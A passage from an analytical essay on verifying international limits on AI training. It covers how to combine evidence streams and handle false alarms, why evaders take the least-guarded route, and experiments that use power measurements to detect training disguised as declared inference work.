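News and intelligence reports can also share a source, as when two newspapers run the same story from one anonymous official. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates of how many AI chips smugglers had taken to China, one from evidence that chips had gone missing on the way to their official buyers and the other from evidence that people were reselling them. The estimates can check each other because they use evidence from different ends of the trade. However, a single indictment might describe both the diversion and the sale, in which case agreement between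 the estimates is weaker support than it looks.

### How many alarms should count as a finding

In the cases so far, no sensor has raised an alarm. More sensors also produce more false alarms, so a Verifier needs a rule for responding to alarms. If three independent sensors each have a 2% false-alarm rate, all three will stay silent about a compliant state 94.1% of the time. A Verifier that treats any alarm as proof of a violation will falsely accuse a compliant state in the other 5.9% of checks. Requiring two alarms makes false accusations much rarer but lets more violators through.

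| What counts as a finding | Honest parties accused | Violators missed if independent | Violators missed with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from a single sensor used alone | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three alarms | 5.9% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| At least two of three | 0.12% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 48.8% | 36.8% |

If the sensors are independent, choosing between the two middle rules involves a tradeoff. Counting any alarm catches nearly every violator but produces about fifty times as many false accusations as requiring two alarms does. Requiring two alarms still catches more violators than a single sensor, with fewer false accusations.

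The case for accusing on a single alarm is much weaker when the sensors share a failure. The single-alarm rule misses 10.1% of violators and the two-alarm rule misses 13.1%, so the first catches only three percentage points more of the violators while producing many more false accusations. A Verifier that suspects its sensors share a weakness should probably require two alarms and look for a stream of evidence without that weakness.

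False alarms can also have a common cause. During a heatwave, cooling systems draw more electricity, which might set off all the power sensors at an honest data centre. If half of each sensor's false alarms came from events like this, honest parties would face accusations in about 1% of checks under the two-alarm rule, more than eight times the figure in the table.

These small error rates add up when the Verifier repeats the check. If it inspects a compliant data centre every month and treats any alarm as a violation, it has a 52% chance of making at least one false accusation within a year. With the two-alarm rule, the chance is 1.4%. Across 100 compliant sites, the 1,200 checks a year would produce about 71 false findings under the any-alarm rule and between one and two under the two-alarm rule. A Verifier that has to withdraw a finding every week or so will soon lose its credibility.

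Repeating a check gives the Verifier more chances to catch a violator, at least where the sensors' misses are random. It helps much less when the sensors share a lasting failure. A supplier bribed in January will probably still be falsifying readings in June, so the violators who paid the bribe can pass every monthly check while false alarms about everyone else accumulate.

The Verifier also has options between accusing a state and ignoring the alarm. Exactly one of three independent sensors raises an alarm in 5.8% of checks on a compliant state (3 × 0.02 × 0.98²) and 9.6% of checks on a violator (3 × 0.80 × 0.20²). The likelihood ratio of compliance to violation is therefore 0.6, and the chance of violation rises from 10% to only about 16%, because the two clean readings offset most of the alarm. With exactly two alarms, the chance would be about 97%.

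Those two results call for different responses. Baker and colleagues list steps for handling ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of the chips in question and partial penalties. One alarm in three seems enough to justify a request for clarification. Two would justify an investigation, which should begin by ruling out a common cause such as the weather.

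### What survives if the inputs are guesses

In practice, most of these inputs would be guesses. No such agreement appears to be in force yet, so there is no record of past cheating from which to estimate the starting 10%. Miss rates are also hard to obtain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to find hidden data centres, concludes that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining their methods. An answer such as 0.09% therefore arguably gives a false impression of precision.

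One response is to vary the guesses and see how the result changes. The next table repeats the calculation for a Verifier that starts out trusting, one that initially puts the chance of a violation at 10%, and one that puts it at 50%.

| Evidence | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's own report | 0.98% | 9.8% | 49.5% |
| One clean sensor | 0.21% | 2.2% | 16.9% |
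| Three clean sensors, shared failure | 0.11% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Three clean sensors, independent | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.84% |

In each row that involves a sensor, the final percentages differ by a factor of about 80 to 100. But the order of the rows never changes, and the shared failure always makes the three sensors' result eleven to thirteen times worse. So two Verifiers who disagree completely about the state's intentions can still agree on which evidence would be worth getting.

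Changing the miss rate gives a similar result. Suppose again that the starting chance of a violation is 10% and half the misses come from a shared failure. If each sensor misses 40% of violators, going from one sensor to three reduces the remaining chance of a violation from 4.3% to 2.4%. If each misses only 5%, it falls from 0.56% to 0.29%. In both cases the two extra sensors remove a bit less than half of the remaining risk, because adding sensors doesn't reduce the shared misses.

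The claim that three clean sensors leave less than one chance in a thousand of a violation is much more fragile. If the shared failure affects 1% of violators, the figure more than doubles, to 0.2%. If it accounts for all of the misses, the figure is 2.3%, about the same as for one sensor. The figure can therefore vary by a factor of 25 depending on how much of their failure the sensors share, and the Verifier probably knows less about that than about any other input.

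Many researchers in nuclear arms control approach this problem with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a table of probabilities for each event. The diagram can show a shared failure as one event with arrows to several sensors, and software then calculates the probabilities for the whole system. *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* describes networks that combine text, sensor output and imagery to assess a country's nuclear activities. In *An in-depth case study*, Beaumont, Day and colleagues modelled an inspection that uses an information barrier, a system that lets an inspector test a warhead without seeing its secret design.

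*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) notes that prior data for arms-control inspections are hard to find, both for the probabilities in a Bayesian network and for the network's structure. It therefore lets the analyst leave some probabilities open and specify only limits on them. The thesis *Model-based analysis of nuclear arms control verification processes* uses the same approach to calculate best and worst cases rather than a single answer.

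The three-sensor example shows why this is useful. Suppose the Verifier knows only that the starting chance of a violation is between 5% and 20%, that each sensor misses between 10% and 40% of violators, and that anywhere from none to all of those misses could be shared. With the false-alarm rate still at 2%, three clean readings leave a chance of violation between 0.006% and 9.6%. Establishing that the sensors were independent would lower the worst case to 1.7%. Establishing instead that each sensor missed exactly 20%, without learning how many misses were shared, would lower it only to 5%. On these figures, finding out whether the sensors can fail together improves the worst case more than measuring each one precisely.

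Evaluations of verification systems often neglect what a second piece of evidence adds. In *Hints and Evidence*, a Los Alamos paper on arms control, Newton (2024) criticises methods that add up the performance and vulnerabilities of individual components and ignore how the components affect each other. Such a method would give three sensors the same score whether or not one bribed firm had supplied all three.

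No calculation can settle how much remaining doubt is acceptable. War on the Rocks describes how negotiators on a nuclear test ban disagreed about how many inspections it would need. Both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they eventually signed left out underground tests, the category that would have needed intrusive checks. A government willing to tolerate a 2% chance of violation could accept the three sensors in the last example if it were sure they were independent. Otherwise, it would have to find another source of evidence or reject the deal.

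## Why the evader takes the least guarded route

The sensors in the earlier example all covered the same violation, so a violator had to get past every one of them. But a state usually has more than one way to train a forbidden model. It can misuse its declared chips or use chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. A power sensor at the declared site can't detect the second method, however accurate it is.

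### The cheapest way through

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, gave computer security a simple way to analyze an attacker's options, with a safe as his first example. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Only the cheapest of these alternatives matters, because a sensible thief will choose it. When an attack requires several steps, their costs add up. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers.

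For a violator, two streams that cover the same violation are joint steps, while streams that cover different violations lie on alternative routes. The cost of evading a whole verification regime is therefore

Cost of evasion = minimum, over all routes, of (the sum of the costs of defeating every stream on that route)

In an earlier example, a hidden second fleet of chips cost a violator $20 billion. Suppose the violator could instead do the forbidden training at a declared site, but would have to defeat a power meter ($10 billion), a network tap ($12 billion) and a whistleblower programme ($8 billion). All these figures are illustrative.

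| Situation | Cost at the declared site | Cost of a hidden fleet | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| New $10 billion stream at the declared site | $40 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| New $15 billion stream against hidden fleets | $30 billion | $35 billion | $30 billion |
| One $5 billion bribe defeats both the meter and the tap | $13 billion | $20 billion | $13 billion |

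The extra stream at the declared site adds nothing to the cost of evasion, because the violator was going to build the hidden fleet anyway. The stream against hidden fleets raises that cost, but only by $10 billion, because the declared site then becomes the cheaper route. A similar limit applies to Schneier's example of a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the thief's cost rises only to $60,000, because the thief can threaten that person instead. Schneier presumes that the $60,000 is the price of hiring thugs to do it.

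The last row shows a shared failure. Adding up the costs assumes that the violator has to pay separately to defeat each stream, but here it doesn't have to. The original regime would deter a violation worth $15 billion, but the compromised one would not.

### What an extra stream is worth

Suppose three independent streams cover misuse of a declared site, and each misses 20% of violators. All three miss with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the Verifier detects 99.2% of violators who take this route. Only one stream covers undeclared sites, and it misses 40% of violators, so the Verifier detects 60% of those who use them. A violator who knows this will use an undeclared site, so the regime as a whole has only a 60% chance of detecting them.

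| Streams in place | Detection at declared sites | Detection at undeclared sites | Regime as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on declared sites, one on undeclared | 99.2% | 60% | 60% |
| A fourth on declared sites | 99.84% | 60% | 60% |
| A second on undeclared sites instead | 99.2% | 84% | 84% |
| A whistleblower programme covering both instead | 99.5% | 76% | 76% |

The fourth stream on declared sites is very sensitive, but it leaves the regime's chance of detection at 60% because the evader can use undeclared sites instead. Adding a weaker stream on undeclared sites raises that chance to 84%. The Verifier would need six such streams on undeclared sites before they were better covered than declared ones.

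The whistleblower programme in the last row is the least sensitive stream in the table, missing 60% of violators as in the earlier example. It still strengthens the regime more than a fourth good sensor at the declared site would, because it covers both routes. This coverage is especially useful to a Verifier that doesn't know which of its routes is weakest.

A list of verification measures is therefore easier to judge if it shows what each measure is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) groups its 28 candidate mechanisms by target: covert projects, declared high-risk organisations, declared chips and the general spread of the technology. Readers can then see whether a proposed regime has ten measures for one target and only one for another.

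According to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*, the IAEA already plans nuclear inspections by analysing the plausible paths by which each state could acquire material for a nuclear weapon, setting objectives for the steps along those paths, and then choosing its measures. By the end of 2022 it had done this for 133 states. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec et al., 2026) describes software that lets IAEA analysts apply a standard coverage goal to each path and work out how reliably they need to detect each step.

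The numbers are hard to find. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, propose a method in which experts grade each step from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost. The method adds the grades along a path and multiplies the miss rates, which are the chances that inspectors miss each step. Analysts can calculate miss rates fairly well for declared facilities, but most had considered it impossible for undeclared ones, which could be anywhere in the country. The simplest of the four remedies Listner and colleagues suggest is to use the 10% miss rate that inspectors can achieve at declared facilities, though they concede that nobody could really validate that figure. Estimates based on past cases would be better grounded, but few violations are known.

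An AI Verifier would be in the same position. The 40% miss rate at undeclared sites determines the result in the table above, and it is the figure the Verifier would find hardest to estimate.

### Where the weakest-link argument fails

Baker and colleagues apply the weakest-link argument to their four subgoals for AI verification. A Prover has to defeat only one subgoal to hide a violation, and a rational Prover will choose the one where the Verifier is least likely to catch it. They therefore approximate the regime's detection rate as that of its weakest subgoal, with two exceptions.

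In the split violation described earlier, the Prover does half of the forbidden run at a declared site and half at an undeclared one. Splitting could make detection more or less likely, depending on how well the streams detect smaller violations. If they detect half-sized violations as reliably as full-sized ones, splitting is a mistake, because the Prover has to get past all four streams and succeeds only 0.3% of the time. But if each half is small enough to hide in the margin of error, and every stream's miss rate rises to 90%, the Prover gets past all four with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, compared with 40% if it used the undeclared site alone. Baker and colleagues' safety margin is meant for this case.

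The other exception arises when the least guarded route is too expensive or too slow. A state that cannot obtain a second fleet might, if desperate enough, misuse its declared chips despite the 99.2% detection rate.

A violator may also be wrong about which route is weakest. If it knew nothing about the streams and chose between the two routes at random, the average detection rate would be about 80% instead of 60%. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of the checks confidential partly for this reason, while opening others to public testing so that both sides can trust them. A Verifier should probably not rely much on secrecy, since a major state's intelligence services will try to find out what it uses.

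### Six layers that each cover every route

The weakest-link argument explains why Baker and colleagues define a layer, unusually, as a set of similar mechanisms with one for each subgoal. Each extra layer therefore adds a mechanism on every route. Without this rule, a regime with six ways of checking declared chips and no way of finding hidden ones could still count as six layers deep.

| Layer | Checks on declared chips | Check for hidden chips |
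|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips sign records of the work they did | The chips refuse to run work that breaks the rules |
| Network taps | Added devices sample the data that passes between chips | Sealed servers refuse such work |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Inspectors track a sample of chips from factory to disposal |
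| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Staff report violations |
| Interviews | Staff give away violations by accident | Staff give away violations by accident |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence from informants, intercepts and hacking | Agencies look for the same evidence |

Baker and colleagues say the two checks for hidden chips in the network-tap and sensor rows could swap places. Neither uses a tap or a meter, since the Verifier can't attach a device to a chip it hasn't found. The layers' names are therefore a poor guide to how they cover the hidden route.

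All three technical checks on that route also depend on the Verifier's knowledge of the chip supply. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips which block forbidden work add only limited redundancy, because the Verifier must first find the chip factories, and perhaps the older data centres, by less technical means. The same seems true of sealed servers and of tracking chips from the factory. If the Verifier doesn't know about a factory, or about a stock of chips from before the agreement, all three checks could miss the same hidden fleet. For hidden chips, the six layers therefore provide roughly three sources of assurance: knowledge of the chip supply, insiders, and electronic intelligence.

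The two off-chip layers overlap in a similar way on declared chips. Baker and colleagues describe only one off-chip method for checking that truthfully described work follows the rules, which is to test the declared models, data and code on separate trusted chips. Both layers appear to depend on this method.

A failure on one route can also weaken the checks on another. For example, the Verifier can repeat part of a declared training run to see whether the results match. This check is stronger if the Prover had no spare computing power to fabricate the results, and the Verifier needs an accurate count of the Prover's chips to be sure of that. Hidden chips would provide spare computing power, so they could also undermine the evidence from the declared site.

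### What the layers have in common

Each layer relies on a different kind of evidence, but whether a violator could defeat several at once depends more on who makes, installs and operates them.

| Shared dependence | Layers affected | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI chips | Security features; to a lesser degree, taps and sensors | A maker builds in a flaw or misstates its chips' performance |
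| Software and computers for analysis | Taps and sensors; security features if the Verifier tests their records on the same system | One intruder alters the results of several checks |
| Installers and inspectors | Taps and sensors; security features if they need tampering inspections | The same crew approves faulty devices of different kinds |
| The Prover's staff | Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence | A small, loyal group keeps the secret |
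| The host government's consent | Every layer except intelligence | The government shuts the Verifier out |

Chip makers have more influence over the external devices than one might expect. A power meter shows how much electricity a chip used, but the Verifier also needs to know how much work the chip can do with it. A maker in the Prover's country could publish false specifications. The Verifier could respond by comparing the chips with known models or taking samples apart. Network taps that capture everything passing between individual chips would require changes to hardware that is often proprietary or packaged with the chips. Taps between servers would be easier to add but would capture less.

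Using separate suppliers for the meters and the taps would remove one of these shared dependencies, and using separate installation teams would remove another. Consent is harder to replace. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This seems right, but the Verifier would then rely less on unproven devices and more on the host government's willingness to admit inspectors.

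Consent differs from the other dependencies because a government that withdraws it by expelling the inspectors alerts the Verifier, whereas a bribed supplier can defeat several streams unnoticed. The greater danger may be a government that stays in the agreement and slowly restricts what inspectors can see, with a plausible excuse each time.

Intelligence is the only layer that works without the Prover's cooperation, but better technical verification could weaken it. Baker and colleagues point out that the technical layers need stronger security for AI systems, which would also protect model weights from theft but might make it harder to gather evidence by hacking. A Verifier that improves one layer should therefore check whether it has weakened another.

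### If the technical layers do not yet work

Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the on-chip and off-chip layers will "likely be circumventable" without substantial progress in research and infrastructure. This is a serious qualification, because those are three of their six layers. In the formula, it means a capable state might be able to defeat the technical streams for very little.

The evidence is strongest for security features in chips. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The external devices avoid some of these problems because their designers can put security ahead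 of speed and the Verifier can fit them to existing chips. But researchers haven't yet solved several problems in interpreting what the devices record.

This could change which route is the weakest. In the detection example, suppose the three streams at the declared site are all technical, and a capable state can defeat each of them 80% of the time. Detection at the declared site then falls from 99.2% to 49%, below the 60% at undeclared sites, so the violator no longer needs a hidden fleet. The two routes are equally risky for the violator when each technical stream misses about 74% of violators. A Verifier that doesn't know whether the actual miss rate is above or below 74% can't tell where to spend its next dollar. Testing the devices against skilled attackers would help it decide.

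For now, verification would have to depend mostly on the layers that rely on people, although Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. They also expect that as AI takes over more AI development, fewer people will know about a violation, which would weaken all three layers at once. But they outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, and most of those problems had received little or no work by early 2025. The 2024 grants they cite for one leading approach totaled $4.1 million. The technical layers may therefore be weak mainly because so few people have tried to build them.

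### When the cheapest route is expensive enough

A costly route deters a violator only if it costs more than the violation is worth, or delays it until it is no longer useful. In the method that Listner and colleagues propose, a state's expected payoff from a route is

(gain × miss rate) − (penalty × detection rate)

If compliance is worth zero, the state will comply when the expected payoff from cheating is negative for every route. The penalty has to be more than two-thirds of the gain at 60% detection, but about a fifth is enough at 84%, and 1% is enough at the declared site, where detection is 99.2%. So the least guarded route also determines how severe the penalty has to be. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violation, so a government can't use it to work out how much detection is enough.

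In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a state responds when it catches a rival violating an agreement. Two rival states pause frontier development and pay to monitor each other, but one may secretly resume. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. In Gan's main example, complying is worth 2.5 to each state, an undetected breakout 3.2, and a race 1.0. A state is indifferent between complying and cheating when its chance of being caught in time is (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

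The 60% in the detection example would pass that test easily, provided the Verifier detected the violation soon enough. But a detection rate high enough to deter cheating may not protect against a state that cheats anyway. At Gan's 32%, such a state would still succeed 68% of the time. This matters if the rival's leaders misjudge the odds or value winning more than the Verifier thinks they do. Stronger protection might also cost more than the parties would pay. On Gan's figures, if the states have a year to respond, the most monitoring that either would find worthwhile catches slightly under half of breakouts in time. Catching 90% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring.

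The Verifier's task also gets harder over time. Both states keep acquiring chips during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it can catch up with the frozen leader. In Gan's example, this takes 12 months if the programme starts when the pause does, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The same monitoring would have a 32% chance of catching the violator in time in the first case and a 17% chance in the second. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or after 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

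Delay can also help the Verifier. A secret programme that began about 19 months into a 24-month pause would need nearly seven months to catch up, but the pause would end in five, so the violation would come too late to matter even if nobody detected it. Anything that slows the violator down has a similar effect, such as having to build its fleet gradually or run its chips below full speed to avoid notice. A stream can therefore help deter violations without detecting any, as long as getting past it takes long enough.

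Gan stresses that his numbers are illustrative, and that no evidence guides how much the states value survival or control over AI. The model also assumes that a state values overtaking the frozen leader for its own sake. In his calibration, the paused leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after it restarts, so a state that cared only about finishing first would gain less from cheating. The exact percentages and dates deserve little confidence. The dependence on time is more general, and it gives the Verifier another reason to recalculate the cheapest route regularly, because as chips become more plentiful, a hidden fleet that was too expensive or too slow in the first year of an agreement may be affordable and fast enough by the third.

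## Measuring what the chips are doing

A state that could usually defeat the technical checks at its declared data centres would not need a hidden fleet. In 2026, researchers published several experiments on how often those checks fail against someone trying to fool them. Most measure electricity, because every operation on a chip uses some and the Verifier can measure it at the cable without opening the machine.

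### Why computation leaves traces

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch uses a little energy, so the current in the supply cable rises and falls with its workload. Training and inference produce different patterns of current because inference only runs the model forward, while each training step also works backward to find how the weights should change and then updates them.

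In a large training run, thousands of chips take these steps together. They compute at high power for part of each second, then draw roughly 30% less while they exchange results, so the whole building's power demand rises and falls about once a second. A data centre that serves customers doesn't show this regular cycle, because requests start and finish at irregular times.

The two kinds of work also differ in network traffic. Chips that train together must send each other large updates to the model's weights, while chips that serve customers mostly pass text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a blog post, estimates that a rack of about 100 high-end chips needs to take in only about 20 kilobytes of text a second. The fast cables between racks carry around 400 gigabytes a second.

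### Counters on the chip and meters outside it

AI chips already have counters that report their power, temperature and clock speed. But the Prover's own software reads those counters, so it could invent the figures or resend figures saved from permitted work, without changing the forbidden run. Unless the Verifier can secure the counters, their readings are a cheap signal, much like the declaration.

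A clamp around the supply cable measures the current the chip draws. If the Verifier owns the clamp and protects it from tampering, the Prover can change the reading only by changing what the chip does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured how much the Prover would have to give up to do that. They clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a chip common in AI data centres, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. A classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not among those examples.

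They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on three and tested it on the fourth. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest one only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights raised that to at least 98%. However, they wrote this rule with the hardest disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one.

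On-chip counters can be as informative as the outside probe if nobody interferes with them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which a classifier using such counters averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty families of disguise, but only 42.6% on the hardest. The probe is more useful mainly because the Prover cannot edit its readings, but the Verifier needs physical access to the hardware and probably people on site to guard the probe.

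### Following the beat of training

Clamping a probe to every chip would take hundreds of thousands of probes, so a meter on the power line of a rack or a whole building would be more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) investigated whether such a meter would still pick up training's regular power fluctuations. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated them with a published model of training power and their own model of inference.

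The beat is hard to follow because its frequency drifts. One overheated chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A simple test for a steady frequency detected 98% of training when the beat was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. Kimpson and his co-authors therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their tracker cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for the strongest sequence of frequencies that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

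With the threshold set to give a false alarm in 1% of five-minute observations, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second smooths away the beat, and detection drops to 32%. An ordinary billing meter, which adds up consumption over many minutes, would be useless for this.

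The simulated Prover tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker caught at least 95% of observations at 43 of them. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid more than a quarter of observations. One version of this disguise hid 55%, but in small-scale training it needed 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. Another hid 73% and needed 93% more. With 93% more compute, a forbidden run that would otherwise take 30,000 chips a little over three months would take them about six. These compute estimates come from training a model with only 30 million weights, and nobody knows whether they hold for the far larger models that an agreement would cover.

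The likelihood ratio shows how much a disguise weakens the evidence. Five minutes without an alarm has a ratio of about 25 (0.99/0.04) if the violator doesn't hide, but only about 1.4 (0.99/0.73) if the violator uses the best disguise.

Watching for longer helps, but the Verifier can't just act on the first alarm. With 288 five-minute observations a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the observations into one running test, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole day. It caught every run using the 55% disguise within six hours, and 87% of those using the 73% disguise within a day. For the 73% disguise, a day without an alarm would then have a likelihood ratio of about 7.7, enough to lower a 10% starting chance of violation to about 1.4%.

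A second or third day without a detection might add little assurance. Nearly all the runs that went undetected on the first day came no closer to being detected as time passed. The simulation also assigned each run's beat at random, so a violator who could choose a favourable beat might escape detection more than 13% of the time.

The tracker can also raise false alarms, because some inference jobs repeat on a regular cycle, and so does the circuit that manages a chip's power. A bigger gap is that the simulation omits large batteries between the chips and the meter, which could flatten the load completely. An operator might install them just to reduce strain on the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter on the chips' side of the battery, or on the battery itself, since its charging would follow the beat.

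### Comparing the current with the declaration

A classifier has to recognise training even when it is disguised in a way nobody has anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested a monitor that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. Scher and Thiergart had discussed this kind of check, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried it with sensors outside the chip.

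The Verifier first records the current while the chip does each permitted kind of work. Kimpson used three kinds: reading customers' prompts, writing answers and standing idle. Software learns from these recordings and scores each new five-second window by how unusual it looks. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

He made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200, including training disguised in five ways. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, although it had learned from none of them. In a continuous test, the chip switched between declared inference and bursts of training that lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor found all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

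The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about 29 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during those 29 minutes of inference, which Kimpson estimates is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. Even at one false alarm every 8.8 hours, monitors on 100,000 chips would send the Verifier more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so it would need to combine readings or watch only a sample of the chips.

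An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary non-AI computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, correctly, because it was not on the list of permitted work. An honest company that forgot to declare a new product would set off the same alarm. Such alarms give the Verifier a reason to ask questions, but the Verifier must use the other evidence to determine whether the chip was training.

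### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson also tested what happens when the reference is incomplete or corrupt. One part of the reference trains the software to recognize declared work, and the other sets the alarm threshold. If a kind of declared work is missing from both parts, the monitor raises false alarms when the chip does that work. When he left out idle time, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the Verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

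The monitor can fail unnoticed if the Prover trains a model while the Verifier is recording. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in the second part would exceed it. Once training makes up about 5% of that part, the threshold rises to the level of training. In his test, adding a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of recordings reduced detection of the best-hidden run from 100% to zero. The monitor also raised fewer alarms about declared work, so it could appear to be working better.

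An honest mistake can have the same effect. When the data used to set the threshold included idle time but the data used to teach the software did not, the monitor missed all 188 bursts of training and raised no alarms during declared work.

One safeguard is to run some known training and check that the monitor flags it. This exposed the honest mistake, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training instead of all of it. It did not expose the corrupted threshold, because that monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training while missing the well-hidden run completely. The test training therefore has to be disguised as declared work as well as a violator could disguise it.

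A corrupted reference can matter much more than the sensor's own errors. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of violators and gives false alarms about 0.6% of compliant parties. A clean result is then almost 1,000 times as likely from a compliant party as from a violator. If one violator in ten corrupts the reference and always escapes, that ratio falls to about 10. The clamp is still accurate, but the Verifier interprets its readings using a reference recording made when it had only the Prover's word for what the chip was doing. Adding sensors that use recordings from the same session would not help, because they would share the same flaw.

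Kimpson concludes that the Verifier must witness the recording under conditions in which the Prover cannot train. The Verifier should also record on several days, because a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Baker and colleagues suggest recording on the Verifier's own chips instead, which keeps the Prover away from the reference but assumes that both sets of chips behave alike. An inspector who witnesses the recording can't see what a chip is computing, so the Verifier needs some other way to confirm that only the declared work ran.

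### How much hidden work the energy total allows

Under an agreement that limits FLOP, a Verifier also needs to know how much computing took place. More computing takes more energy, so a Verifier might hope to calculate the amount of computing from the energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out the limits of this method in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed price in energy. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the price varied by a factor of about 13 with the number format (how many digits the chip keeps for each number), and by almost two with the actual numbers it multiplied. The Verifier sees only the total. To avoid false accusations, it has to accept any total that honest work could explain at the highest plausible price. A violator can do its declared work more cheaply than that and spend the difference on hidden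 work:

Hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × gap between highest and lowest price + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest price of a hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the upper bound on it is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit.

In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one uses at least 0.51. The difference between the low and high figures for declared work leaves enough energy for hidden work worth 90% of the chip's capacity, since 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 is about 0.90. Uncertainty about the chip's overhead adds another 26%, for a total of 116%. The time limit also gives 116%, because 58% of the time is free and hidden work in a more compact number format can run twice as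 fast. Declaring less work would reduce the energy uncertainty that conceals the hidden work, and declaring more would leave less time for it.

With a bound of 116%, an energy total alone may not rule out a second full workload on the same chip. The bound is pessimistic because a violator may not be able to get every advantage at once. But Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy, in which the cheating runs hid up to 41% of the chip's capacity. The most a violator can hide is therefore between 41% and 116% of capacity.

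The bound falls if the Verifier knows more. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 34% |
| Hidden work costs as much energy as a realistic AI workload | 7.1% |
| The chip was already warm and loaded, which narrows the overhead | 5.9% |

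The second row works only if the Verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, and nobody can yet measure that in a way a rival could trust. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 100%. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the violator and the state of the chip, which a meter cannot confirm.

As a rough illustration, suppose these shares held for a fleet of 100,000 chips. Hidden work at 41% would be equivalent to the work of 41,000 chips, which could reach the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 70 days. At 5.9%, reaching the limit would take about 16 months. Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a bound for a whole facility, and they measured energy in the laboratory with the chip's own counter. A meter outside the chip would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would loosen the bound.

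### How far the power results reach

These experiments answer different questions, and none has yet taken place at the scale of a data centre.

| Method | Tested on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising training from one chip's current | A single H200 | New disguises and other chips |
| Tracking the beat in a building's power | Simulated readings | Real facilities and batteries |
| Comparing a chip's current with declared work | A single H200 | Many chips and varied services |
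| Bounding hidden work from total energy | A100s, one at a time | Whole facilities and outside meters |

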